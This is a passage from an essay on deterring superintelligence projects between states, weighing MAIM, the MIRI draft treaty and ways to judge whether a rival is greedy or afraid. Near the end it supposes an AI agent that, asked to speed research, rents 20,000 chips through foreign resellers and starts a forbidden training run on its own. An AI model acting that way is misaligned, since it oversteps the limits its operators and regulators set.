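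Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection instead of research, and rivals can steer it toward safer methods by aiming their threats at the riskiest ones. The second argument is stronger. If B could gain 7 by a slower route that its rivals tolerate, and sabotage would close that route too, the threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.25. MAIM would then deter recursion much more easily than AI development in general, because B would still have the slower route to lose.

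### Ambition in the builder, fear in the saboteur

Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state pursuing superintelligence is the one seeking total power. They say Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

AI enforcement proposals attribute sabotage to fear and the AI project that provokes it to ambition. But under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that sabotages its rival's project will often have one of its own, which it will attribute to fear of that rival. The British officer Nicholson judged railways on the Persian-Afghan border the same way, calling a British line defensive and a Russian one offensive.

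Hendrycks and Khoja could say that B's motive doesn't matter, since a system that would let B dominate everyone is dangerous even if B built it out of fear. That is a good reason for rivals to want to stop B, but a threat may not stop B, because a frightened government may respond by hiding the project.

They also say that if a state hardens its project against sabotage and refuses transparency and talks despite milder escalations, competing states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". In the spiral model, this is the step at which the threatener takes a frightened state's precautions as proof of hostility.

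B's hardening is weak evidence that B is greedy if frightened states harden almost as often as greedy ones. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 0.3 chance that B is greedy, and expects a greedy state to harden with probability 0.9 and a frightened one with probability 0.8. Seeing B harden should raise the rival's estimate only from 0.30 to 0.33. Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind a state that also refuses every offer to talk, which is better evidence. If a greedy state would do both with probability 0.9 but a frightened one with probability only 0.3, the estimate rises to 0.56. But even a frightened B has a reason to refuse inspectors, since they would learn where to aim an attack.

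### MAIM's answers to the spiral model

To limit the risk of escalation, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss which developments would provoke sabotage, verify one another's work, and avoid hardening data centres in ways that look like a drastic escalation. The original proposal also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. This is one of its most sensible features, given the evidence that deaths provoke the state attacked.

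These measures make accidents and misunderstandings less likely, but they give B little assurance that compliance will protect it. To comply, B must keep its projects visible and easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja also count it as an advantage that MAIM works even if nobody can trace an attack to its source, but this is a serious defect for assurance. If B's data centre failed after B had complied, B could not tell whether the equipment had malfunctioned or a rival had broken its promise, or which rival was responsible.

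Vague red lines cause a similar problem. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the American power grid to test the limit. The example is weak evidence, because rivals may not have wanted to attack the grid in peacetime anyway. Uncertainty may still make a greedy state cautious, but a frightened state needs to know what it can do without being attacked, and it can't learn that from a vague line.

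Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing talks to make the lines clearer. They say that if talks fail, a state can learn from early acts of sabotage that it has crossed a line. B might interpret the sabotage that way, or it might conclude that the attack it feared had begun.

Hendrycks and Khoja's most general defence of MAIM is that the danger comes from the race. They expect rivals to consider sabotage, and a state with a weak AI programme even to consider preventive war, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. On this view, MAIM only brings order to what would happen anyway. This is a fair argument for MAIM over an uncontrolled race, but a weaker one for MAIM over a coordinated halt, which Barnett and Scher think carries a much lower risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that wary states won't accept a halt until somebody can detect and stop violations, so threats have to come first. If the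 spiral model is right about those states, the early threats could use up the trust that the later agreement needs.

### Sabotage by mistake

According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, plans of this kind all assume that outsiders can detect some level of AI progress and that stopping a project at that level prevents superintelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold disputes the assumption about detection. He thinks chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less than its American counterparts. Work on superintelligence may also advance in sudden jumps and take place across many laboratories.

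Because of these difficulties, a rival may miss a real breakthrough or sabotage a harmless project. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a surge towards superintelligence.

False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones if forbidden projects are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 large AI projects are forbidden, and intelligence agencies flag 4 of those 5 along with 10 of the 95 lawful ones. If their governments sabotaged every flagged project, 10 of the 14 targets would be lawful, and the developers of those 10 would learn that obeying the limits had not protected them.

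Arnold also describes what he calls a preemptive spiral. Each side reasons that it will be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, so it should attack first. Neither side has to misread the other's character, so this is closer to Van Evera's tragedy, in which states knowingly threaten each other because they see no other way to be safe, than to his spiral model.

Watching more closely might not help, since spying on a rival's progress looks much like stealing its research. Both governments would have reasons to hide their work and to spread false reports that understated it. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate than American ones, although Chinese companies publish many of their models. If so, the United States is more likely to raise a false alarm. He still regards MAIM as a useful starting point and wants governments to track more signs of progress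 and agree on clear thresholds for action.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. States would misjudge one another without MAIM too, but MAIM adds to the risk because a government with sabotage plans ready can act on a misjudgement faster than one that first has to draw up plans.

### Do rivals see the same danger?

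Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney think MAIM would lack nuclear deterrence's reliable retaliation and clear attribution. They also doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, because the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could turn those months into an enormous lead. If Wildeford and Delaney are right that a decisive advantage is unlikely, MAIM has less to prevent and B has less reason to panic about a rival.

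Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis, one of the drafters of the MIRI treaty, question whether governments have enough foresight to behave as MAIM expects. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence services spy on rivals and cyber commands prepare cyberattacks even when little is at stake. They add that we should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to the importance of AI as American ones.

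That assumption is important, and Hendrycks and Khoja offer little evidence for it. If Chinese leaders thought of a large training run as an ordinary industrial project, they would see sabotage as an unprovoked attack, and the threat of it as another attempt to contain China. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as officials grasp the danger. A government that made threats before its rival's view had changed would be relying on an understanding the rival did not share.

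### Resilience instead of sabotage

Other RAND work suggests a different approach. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry better able to survive disruption. They draw on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and attribute much of the danger to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

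Making AI projects resilient to attack is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which depends on projects remaining vulnerable. Resilience fits the spiral model, since a state that can survive an attack has less reason to strike first or to rush. But it would also protect a state that was really seeking dominance. Which policy is safer depends largely on what the first superintelligence could do. If its owner could disarm everyone else, rivals would be foolish to help protect the project. If other states could catch up or withstand the shock, protection would lower everyone's fear with little downside.

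A government might pursue resilience for itself while applying MAIM to its rivals. If its rivals did the same, each state would understand its own reasons for hardening its data centres but suspect the others' reasons. Jervis thinks many arms races look this way to the states in them.

### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would begin with the United States and China, which would also be the first members of its Executive Council. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². It would also ban keeping more than about 16 advanced chips together outside monitored facilities, so State B's undeclared cluster would clearly violate it.

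Article XI sets out what happens when one member suspects another:

1. The member tells B, the Executive Council and the director-general of its concern. B has 36 hours to acknowledge this and five days to explain itself.
2. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the member can ask the Council to help resolve it, perhaps through a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a suspected site at short notice. The Council must approve an inspection by consensus, and B then has 24 hours to let inspectors in.
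3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make B give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII.

If the Council acted at once, inspectors could reach B's site in about a week. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days for the explanation alone. The speed reduces the risk that B finishes before the regime agrees on a response, a risk that would weaken any threat. The drafters also hope it will persuade members to wait for a ruling before using force. But it would leave a frightened government very little time to decide whether to admit inspectors.

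Article XII allows members to sabotage, seize or destroy the means of building superintelligence when they have credible evidence of a violation. Such action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in urgent situations, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council.

Members may not use an action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a government, seizing resources or pursuing wider military aims. When a state acts, it must publish a statement at the start, or as soon as security permits, that explains its purpose, names the activities and assets it is targeting, and commits it to stop once stated conditions are met. Other members agree not to retaliate against an action within these limits or treat it as provocative. The Council reviews each action and can apply the penalties in Article XI to a state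 that has misused its powers.

Scher and colleagues note that similar agreements often leave the threat of force unspoken. They make it explicit because they consider deterrence central to the treaty and think it works better when states know what to expect. Doing so also lets them specify the threat's limits. They want force to remain available even against governments that "wrongly perceive" a recklessly built superintelligence as beneficial. The government they want to deter may therefore be mistaken rather than greedy or afraid, and a threat can stop it without changing its mind.

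The proposed treaty addresses the spiral model mostly in its articles on inspection. It assumes that every member will want proof that the others have no secret project, and that members could cheat out of suspicion if nobody can detect cheating. The treaty's technical body would have to share everything it collects with the United States and China, so that each could check the other. No other country is guaranteed this access, so a smaller state might have to take their word for much of what was found.

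### Would the limits reassure State B?

The ban on wider aims would reassure a government that feared invasion or overthrow. Iraq's leaders feared this in the 1990s, and Libya's had reason to in 2011. The ban would do much less to reassure a government that fears falling behind in AI, because the treaty commits its members to attacking what that government relies on for safety.

B would also learn little from a state's signature, since a hostile state could sign Article XII as readily as a benign one. The public statement would help somewhat, because B and the other members could compare what the attacker did with what it had said it would do. But the statement would come only with the attack or after it, and a state that sabotaged B covertly could delay it by saying that security did not yet permit one.

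A bigger weakness is that a single member can use force on its own judgement and face review afterwards, while a challenge inspection needs the Council's approval by consensus. Attacking B's site is therefore procedurally easier than inspecting it. The attacker might well be the United States or China, and both would sit on the Council that reviewed the attack. Article XII also permits a response but does not require one, so B would learn something from who chose to act and against whom.

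The last-resort rule also has a gap because it doesn't apply in urgent situations. A training run that could finish within weeks is nearly always urgent, so members could skip sanctions in many of the cases the treaty exists to handle.

B could not make itself safe by withdrawing. Under Article XV, a state must give a year's notice before it withdraws, must hand over or destroy its large chip clusters, and remains subject to Article XII afterwards. These terms close an obvious loophole for a greedy state. They also remove the right to resume work if a rival cheats, which would have been one of the better protections for a frightened state.

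The promise not to retaliate could keep a conflict from spreading if B's allies honoured it, but it is unlikely to calm B itself. In the survey experiment by Dafoe and colleagues, a death caused by an opponent made people more willing to fight, and a clause against retaliation would probably have little effect on that. Article XII also applies to states that never joined, which have not made the promise.

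The drafters' precedents include the sabotage of Iranian centrifuges, reportedly by the United States and Israel; the 1998 bombing of Iraq; and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that states do use force to stop weapons programmes. A government in B's position would probably also see them as evidence of how the treaty's leading members behave.

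The limits would do more to restrain a benign enforcer than to reassure a frightened target. Some fairly small changes would help, such as requiring the Council's approval for force except in a narrowly defined emergency. But the Council needs consensus, so either founding member could block action against itself. The drafters probably let individual states act because the treaty would otherwise be unenforceable against the two countries most able to break it.

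### The case for hardly any enforcement

Katzke and Futerman reject the view that a treaty on superintelligence needs military threats, because they think even limited trust would keep states from building superintelligence. They put little weight on public commitments to cooperate, which they think cannot change a state's payoffs when its survival is at stake. Instead, inspection could create the initial trust, and a record of compliance would strengthen it.

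An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, starts from similar assumptions but reaches a much gloomier conclusion. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. Each has a reason to launch an unfinished system because the winner would take everything, while the risk of extinction would be shared. The essay concludes that mutual destruction no longer deters and that trust cannot stop the race.

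The essay's conclusion about trust goes further than its argument supports. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to B, and that catastrophe and defeat are each worth −100. If B launches a system first, it has a 50 percent chance of catastrophe and otherwise wins, so launching is worth −45 on average. Waiting is worth −100 if its rival launches and 0 if its rival also waits, so B prefers to wait whenever it thinks its rival is more than 55 percent likely to wait. Fear drives the race in the essay, as in the spiral model, and enough trust would end it. A state that felt trapped in such a race would have little to lose by ignoring a threat.

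The main objection to Katzke and Futerman is that they assume states already agree about the danger. With the same values as before, B may build superintelligence even if it knows that nobody else will. If B puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, building is worth −1 and B holds back. At 5 percent, building is worth 4.5 and B goes ahead. Both estimates are well within the range of ordinary disagreement among experts. A state that wanted only safety would put little value on winning and would hold back at either estimate, but an ambitious or optimistic state would not.

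Katzke and Futerman can answer that they never claimed all states are like this. They adopt the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, and show that those assumptions favour cooperation instead. The argument is a good reply to those people, but a weaker guide to designing a treaty, which has to work on governments that think the danger is small. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

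Katzke and Futerman don't give up threats entirely, either. They accept that a country building superintelligence would probably provoke a conflict with its adversaries, and say that once leaders understood this, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". That prospect is an unspoken deterrent threat. It would frighten B less than an ultimatum would, but B would have to work out for itself what would provoke or prevent an attack.

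## How an AI regime could tell which model applies

Officials who have made up their minds about State B can fit almost anything it does to their view. If they distrust B, they can call it a show when B opens a site to visitors and suspect B of hiding something when it closes one. Jervis, quoted in Domsalla's notes, advises people debating policy to ask what the adversary could do that they would count as evidence against their own view. An official who thinks B is greedy would have to name something that a greedy B would be unlikely to do. If the official can't name anything, their opinion doesn't depend on B's conduct.

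Officials need to write down what the evidence would mean before it arrives. In the mid-1950s the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles saw a threatening motive in Soviet arms cuts. Jervis uses this as an example of a common bias, in which leaders see hostility in acts that a disinterested observer would call at least partly cooperative. If Dulles had written down in advance what an arms cut would mean, he would at least have had to explain any change of mind.

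### Signs to look for

| B's conduct | What the spiral model expects of a security-seeking B | What the deterrence model expects of a greedy B |
|---|---|---|
| Response to an offer of inspection for all members | Accepts, if the findings cannot guide an attack | Refuses or stalls, because inspectors would expose its project |
| Guarantees it asks for | Protection from cheating rivals and undeserved punishment | Exemptions, or a higher cap for itself |
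| Use of its money | Protects the sites it has | Enlarges its training runs |
| Response to a concession | Eases off, if the concession addresses its fear | Raises its demands |
| Response when rivals slow down | Slows down too | Keeps going and takes the lead |
| Concealment | Hides chips from attackers | Hides chips from enforcers |

The regime can learn very little from concealment, because both models predict it, even though it is the sign most likely to impress people. The regime could learn more by offering to send B inspectors from a neutral country who would not pass on the locations of B's chips. If B were hiding the chips only to protect them from attack, it would have less reason to refuse.

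A request for guarantees is easy to mistake for a threat. In 1973 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Richard Nixon that the situation in the Middle East was unacceptable. Jervis thinks the Soviets may have believed they were giving the warning that a recent agreement required, but the Americans took it as a threat. The regime could make the same mistake if B said it could not stay within the limits while a rival's data centre remained closed to inspectors.

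Offering B a choice between protection and growth is more informative than offering protection alone, although a frightened B might choose growth because it wants extra chips as insurance. New demands after a concession can also mislead, because a frightened B will ask again if the regime gives it a permit when it wanted protection from a rival.

The models disagree most about how B would respond to a threat, but the regime can observe that only after it has made one.

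### Whether fear alone could explain B's conduct

The examples in Glaser's *Fear Factor* suggest some useful comparisons for recognizing a security dilemma, though the article contains no checklist.

One way to tell which model applies is to compare what a state builds with what it needs for its safety. Under President Barack Obama, the United States moved more forces to East Asia as China's conventional forces grew. China thought the American forces already there were sufficient for their stated purposes, so it took the additions as a sign of aggression. A regime that compared a state's chips with its apparent needs would face the same difficulty, because the state might disagree about how much was enough.

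Timing can help too. In one reading that Glaser discusses, Russia had designs on Ukraine well before NATO moved towards admitting it, and NATO's expansion then made Russia insecure as well. If B's planning documents showed that it designed its cluster years before anyone threatened it or suspected a rival, fear would be a less convincing explanation, though B might have been afraid for longer than outsiders knew.

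States that are both greedy and insecure will show both sets of signs. Glaser suggests that if Russia is such a state, NATO may have suffered the drawbacks of both firmness and restraint by holding out the possibility of Ukrainian membership without granting it, which alarmed Russia without deterring an invasion. A regime that spent a year publicly debating whether to disable B's cluster would make a similar mistake, because it would give B a reason to hurry and a year to act.

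### From signs to a probability

Suppose that the regime begins with a 0.5 probability that B is a security-seeking state and otherwise thinks it is greedy. It then makes three observations:

| Observation | Probability if B is security-seeking | Probability if B is greedy | Regime's estimate that B is security-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0.50 |
| B accepts inspection if others do | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
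| B had concealed its cluster | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| B protects its sites instead of enlarging training | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The regime starts with odds of 1 to 1 that B is security-seeking. A security-seeking B is three times as likely as a greedy one to accept inspection, so acceptance raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. Concealment leaves the odds unchanged. Protection doubles them to 6 to 1, a probability of about 0.86.

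A greedy B conceals its cluster 70 percent of the time, so concealment fits greed. It fits the other explanation equally well, but an official who looked only at the greedy column would not see that.

The calculation treats each sign as independent evidence. If the same cautious minister in B decided both to accept inspection and to protect the sites, the second decision may add no evidence, in which case the estimate should stay at 0.75. A regime that counted ten signs of one attitude separately could become far too confident.

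The starting estimate also matters. An official who began at 0.2 and agreed with every number in the table would finish at 0.6. That official and a colleague who finished at 0.86 could recommend different policies, but they would know that they disagreed about B's earlier record, not the new evidence.

Nobody could easily check whether 0.86 was right. Jervis points out that if someone expects an event to happen nine times out of ten, one failure does not prove the judgement wrong, and international politics offers few repeated cases. He adds that a state's intentions may remain unclear even after historians have access to all its records. The numbers are therefore more useful for finding where people disagree than for measuring B's motives.

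### When to threaten

*When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Schaub 2009) describes two serious errors. One is to make no threat when an adversary needs deterring. Schaub's examples are Dean Acheson's 1950 speech, which left South Korea outside the American defensive perimeter, and a July 1990 meeting at which the American ambassador failed to tell Saddam Hussein that the United States would defend Kuwait by force. The other error is to try to deter an adversary that was not going to act, which can provoke it. Schaub's example is Khrushchev's missiles in Cuba, which he thinks were meant to deter an American attempt at regime change that Khrushchev wrongly believed was coming.

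For an AI regime, suppose that threatening a frightened B costs 60 and being lenient with a greedy B costs 100, while the right policy for either costs nothing. If p is the probability that B is security-seeking, the regime should threaten when

60p < 100(1 − p)

which means when p is below 0.625. At 0.86, a threat has an expected cost of about 51 and leniency about 14, so the regime should hold back.

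People who fear a catastrophe from AI will say that 100 is far too low. If leniency towards a greedy B leads to a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, the threshold rises to 1,000/1,060, or 0.94. The regime should then threaten B even at 0.86, and by the same reasoning it should threaten almost everyone.

But a threat to a frightened B might start a secret race that ends in the same catastrophe. If the chance of that is 0.3, the loss from a needless threat is 60 + 300, or 360, and the threshold falls to 0.74, so holding back is the better choice at 0.86. If that outcome were certain, the threshold would be 0.49, lower than it was when the calculation left out catastrophe. High stakes therefore favour whichever policy makes the catastrophe less likely, whether that means threatening or holding back, and the two models disagree about which policy does so.

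Jervis cites Richard Perle, then an aide to an American senator, who considered only the danger of too little firmness. Perle argued that if the United States was in doubt about Soviet intentions, it should build up its arms, because the build-up would be necessary if the Soviets were aggressive and would only waste money if they weren't. In the formula, this puts the harm from needless firmness near zero, so firmness is the better choice at almost any value of p.

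The regime could also combine firmness with reassurance. Jervis recommends this because the policy should not fail disastrously if it rests on a mistaken assumption. The regime might offer reciprocal inspection and a guarantee against further demands, with a moderate penalty if B refuses. Suppose the loss from this policy is 20 if B is frightened and 30 if B is greedy. With the original losses of 60 and 100, the combined policy is best when p is between about 0.43 and 0.78. Below that range a plain threat is better, and above it plain leniency is. Jervis warns that the combination is difficult and that neither governments nor scholars have fully worked out how to do it.

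### What leaders and intelligence services notice

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines how governments judge an adversary's long-term intentions. It uses interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

Leaders relied heavily on their existing beliefs and on vivid impressions from personal meetings, including an adversary's tone of voice and mood. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues repeatedly cited Hitler's private assurances. Reagan's meetings with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev helped change his view of Soviet intentions, as did Gorbachev's substantial concessions.

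Intelligence services relied on counts of weapons and forces, which they had the most expertise in collecting. Throughout the 1930s the British Chiefs of Staff inferred Germany's intentions largely from its readiness for war, and in April 1938 they estimated that it would not be ready before January 1942.

An AI regime would probably have the same division. Its inspectors would report how many chips B had, while its presidents and prime ministers would remember how B's leader behaved in person. Neither kind of information is much evidence about the signs in the table. The regime could ask leaders to record their estimate of p before and after a summit. Their advisers could then at least see if it jumped from 0.4 to 0.8 with no change in B's conduct.

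Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in American intelligence estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to predict future Soviet forces, then used the predicted forces to infer Soviet intentions. Analysts might likewise assume that B wants superintelligence, predict that it will therefore fill a half-empty data centre with chips, and then cite the predicted chips as evidence that it wants superintelligence.

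Some leaders never changed their minds about the Soviets. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, still thought they were expansionist after Gorbachev's concessions, and Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought they were merely opportunistic after they invaded Afghanistan. The problem therefore affects trusting officials as well as suspicious ones, though Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it.

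These cases don't show which evidence a regime should prefer, because Yarhi-Milo did not ask whether the judgements were correct. Even a correct judgement may be weak evidence that the method behind it was sound. The British diplomat Robert Vansittart was right about Hitler from early on, but Jervis doubts that he reasoned better or had more evidence than colleagues who disagreed with him.

### Small test moves

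The regime could propose a small step that both sides could reverse, instead of waiting for signs. For example, B and its main rival might pause training for two months while inspectors watched the power supply at both sites.

Scholars disagree about how much such steps can reveal. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* describes a dispute between offensive realists, who think that states cannot know one another's motives, and defensive realists, who think that a state can reveal its motives by changing its military posture. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) finds that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy states will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

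The size of the step matters. With a starting estimate of 0.5, three proposals might work out as follows:

| Proposal | Chance that a frightened B accepts | Chance that a greedy B accepts | Estimate that B is security-seeking if it accepts | Estimate if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-week pause | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Two-month pause | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Permanent shutdown | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

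A greedy B could easily accept the shortest pause, one week, so acceptance proves little. Agreeing to a permanent shutdown would be very strong evidence that B is not greedy, but hardly any state would agree. A refusal moves the estimate only from 0.50 to 0.48, so a regime that began with that demand would be badly wrong to take the refusal as proof of greed. The two-month pause is the most useful test because the regime learns something from either answer.

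In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested this reasoning with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played in pairs for money. A computer secretly made each player benign or hostile. Benign players earned most when both sides cooperated, while hostile players earned most by exploiting a partner who cooperated. Each pair played two rounds, and the researchers varied the stakes of the first.

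When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves, so a cooperative move was weak evidence that a player was benign. When the first round was worth twice as much as the second, they made nearly 85 percent of those moves, but they cooperated less often because they had more to lose. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were moderate, as Kydd's theory predicts.

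The test moves worked less well than the theory predicts. When players began with only a one-in-three chance that their partner was benign, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even after moderate stakes in the first. In theory, some size of first step should let benign players identify each other, however little trust they start with. A regime that planned to win B over with test moves would therefore do better to start before trust collapsed. The students had only a few dollars at risk and could not consult advisers or spy on their partners, so the exact percentages may not apply to governments.

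A pause in AI work is attractive because B can switch its chips back on if the rival cheats, but a greedy B can do the same once it has won the regime's trust. It could also continue the work on rented chips abroad while inspectors watched the idle cluster. The inspectors would need to look for unusual activity elsewhere, and if they couldn't, the pause would be weaker evidence that B isn't greedy.

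### Faked signs

If the regime publishes its list of signs, a greedy B can copy them. For example, if a greedy B learns how favourably the regime treats states that accept inspection, the chance that it accepts might rise from 0.2 to 0.5. Acceptance would then raise the regime's estimate that B is not greedy from 0.50 to only 0.55, instead of 0.75.

Secrecy also has a drawback, because a frightened B can't use a list it hasn't seen to clear itself of suspicion. The regime could publish the signs that are hard to fake, such as a long pause under inspection, and keep secret those that are easy to fake, such as the tone of B's official newspapers. It would also have to treat each published sign as weaker evidence as states learned to imitate it.

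The regime could ask B what it wants. Jervis notes that the United States asked Stalin this soon after the Second World War, and that British officials often discussed asking Hitler. B can easily lie, but its answer can still be useful if the regime compares it with what B accepts later. If B asks for protection from a rival and then turns down a good offer of protection, that is evidence that it wants something else.

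B's private messages might be better evidence, but they are most convincing when B doesn't know the regime is reading them. One historian argued that the czar's telegrams to his ambassador in London would have reassured a nineteenth-century British cabinet that greatly exaggerated Russian ambitions. Jervis objects that a government could use its messages to deceive if it knew others were reading them. The regime could never be sure that B didn't know, and it could not show the messages to doubtful members without risking its source.

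### Judges who are also suspects

Domsalla's notes include Jervis's warning that it is dangerous to let people with an interest in a policy judge how well it works. An agency that had spent years preparing to sabotage B's cluster would be a poor judge of whether sabotage was necessary.

A council of governments has a worse version of this problem, because its members may be breaking the limits themselves. On the Executive Council in MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would each be the other's main suspect. A member with its own secret cluster might condemn B to remove a competitor, or go easy on B so that the council would set a demanding standard of proof before the member's own case came up. Other members could infer little about its motives from either vote.

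Analysts from countries without large AI projects could write the assessment of B. They would have less at stake, but they would depend on the leading members for satellite images and intercepted messages, and those members could choose what to share. Removing B's name from the file would be of limited help, because so few countries could own a cluster of that size that the analysts could guess which one it was.

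Schaub recommends that analysts write at least two rival accounts of an adversary, each with its own list of indicators. One explains the adversary's conduct by its aims abroad, and the other by its leaders' needs at home. The domestic account matters for an AI regime because leaders who run a forbidden cluster to win support at home may welcome a public threat that gives them a foreign enemy. The regime would also need to split the account of B's foreign aims into one based on greed and one based on fear.

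The council could also ask each member to fill in the table of signs about its own conduct. A government that explained its own hidden chips as a precaution against attack would find it harder to present B's hidden chips as proof of ambition.

### Violations nobody intended

All of these methods assume that B's government chose to do what the regime observed. Domsalla's notes quote Jervis as writing that people commonly see other states' behaviour as "more centralized, planned, and coordinated than it is". Leaders know that their own governments are full of bargaining and confusion, but they overestimate how much control other leaders have over theirs.

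Deterrence planning can include the same mistake. Schaub quotes an American military document on deterrence that assumes the actions to be deterred result from deliberate decisions and not from accidents, where there is no decision for a threat to influence.

AI makes unintended violations easier because software can now take many steps without a person approving each one. A company in B might tell an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, to speed up a research project. The agent could then rent 20,000 chips through resellers in four countries and start a training run above the limit. To the regime, the resellers would look like an attempt to hide and the foreign sites like dispersal, so it would see a plan even though no one in the company or the government had made one.

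The regime can allow for this by adding accident as a third explanation. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.4 to fear, 0.4 to greed and 0.2 to accident, and B then reports its own violation and stops the run. If a frightened government would do that with probability 0.1, a greedy one with probability 0.05 and one that had discovered an accident with probability 0.7, the probability of an accident rises from 0.2 to 0.7.

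A greedy government would soon learn to call every violation an accident. The regime could therefore require B to hand over the records of the company's instructions to the agent, which would be harder to fake than a press statement. It could also require better controls and treat a second accident of the same kind with much more suspicion.

Threats still have a role here, but they would have to target carelessness. If the regime penalizes B's government for any violation on its territory, whatever the cause, B has a reason to supervise its companies and their AI systems. For B to report violations, the penalty for a reported violation must be lower than the expected penalty for hiding it. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a reported violation and 40 for a hidden one that the regime discovers. With a 0.3 chance of discovery, the expected penalty for hiding is 12, so B does better to report. If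 the chance falls to 0.2, the expected penalty is only 8, and the regime would have to cut the penalty for reported violations below that to keep B reporting.
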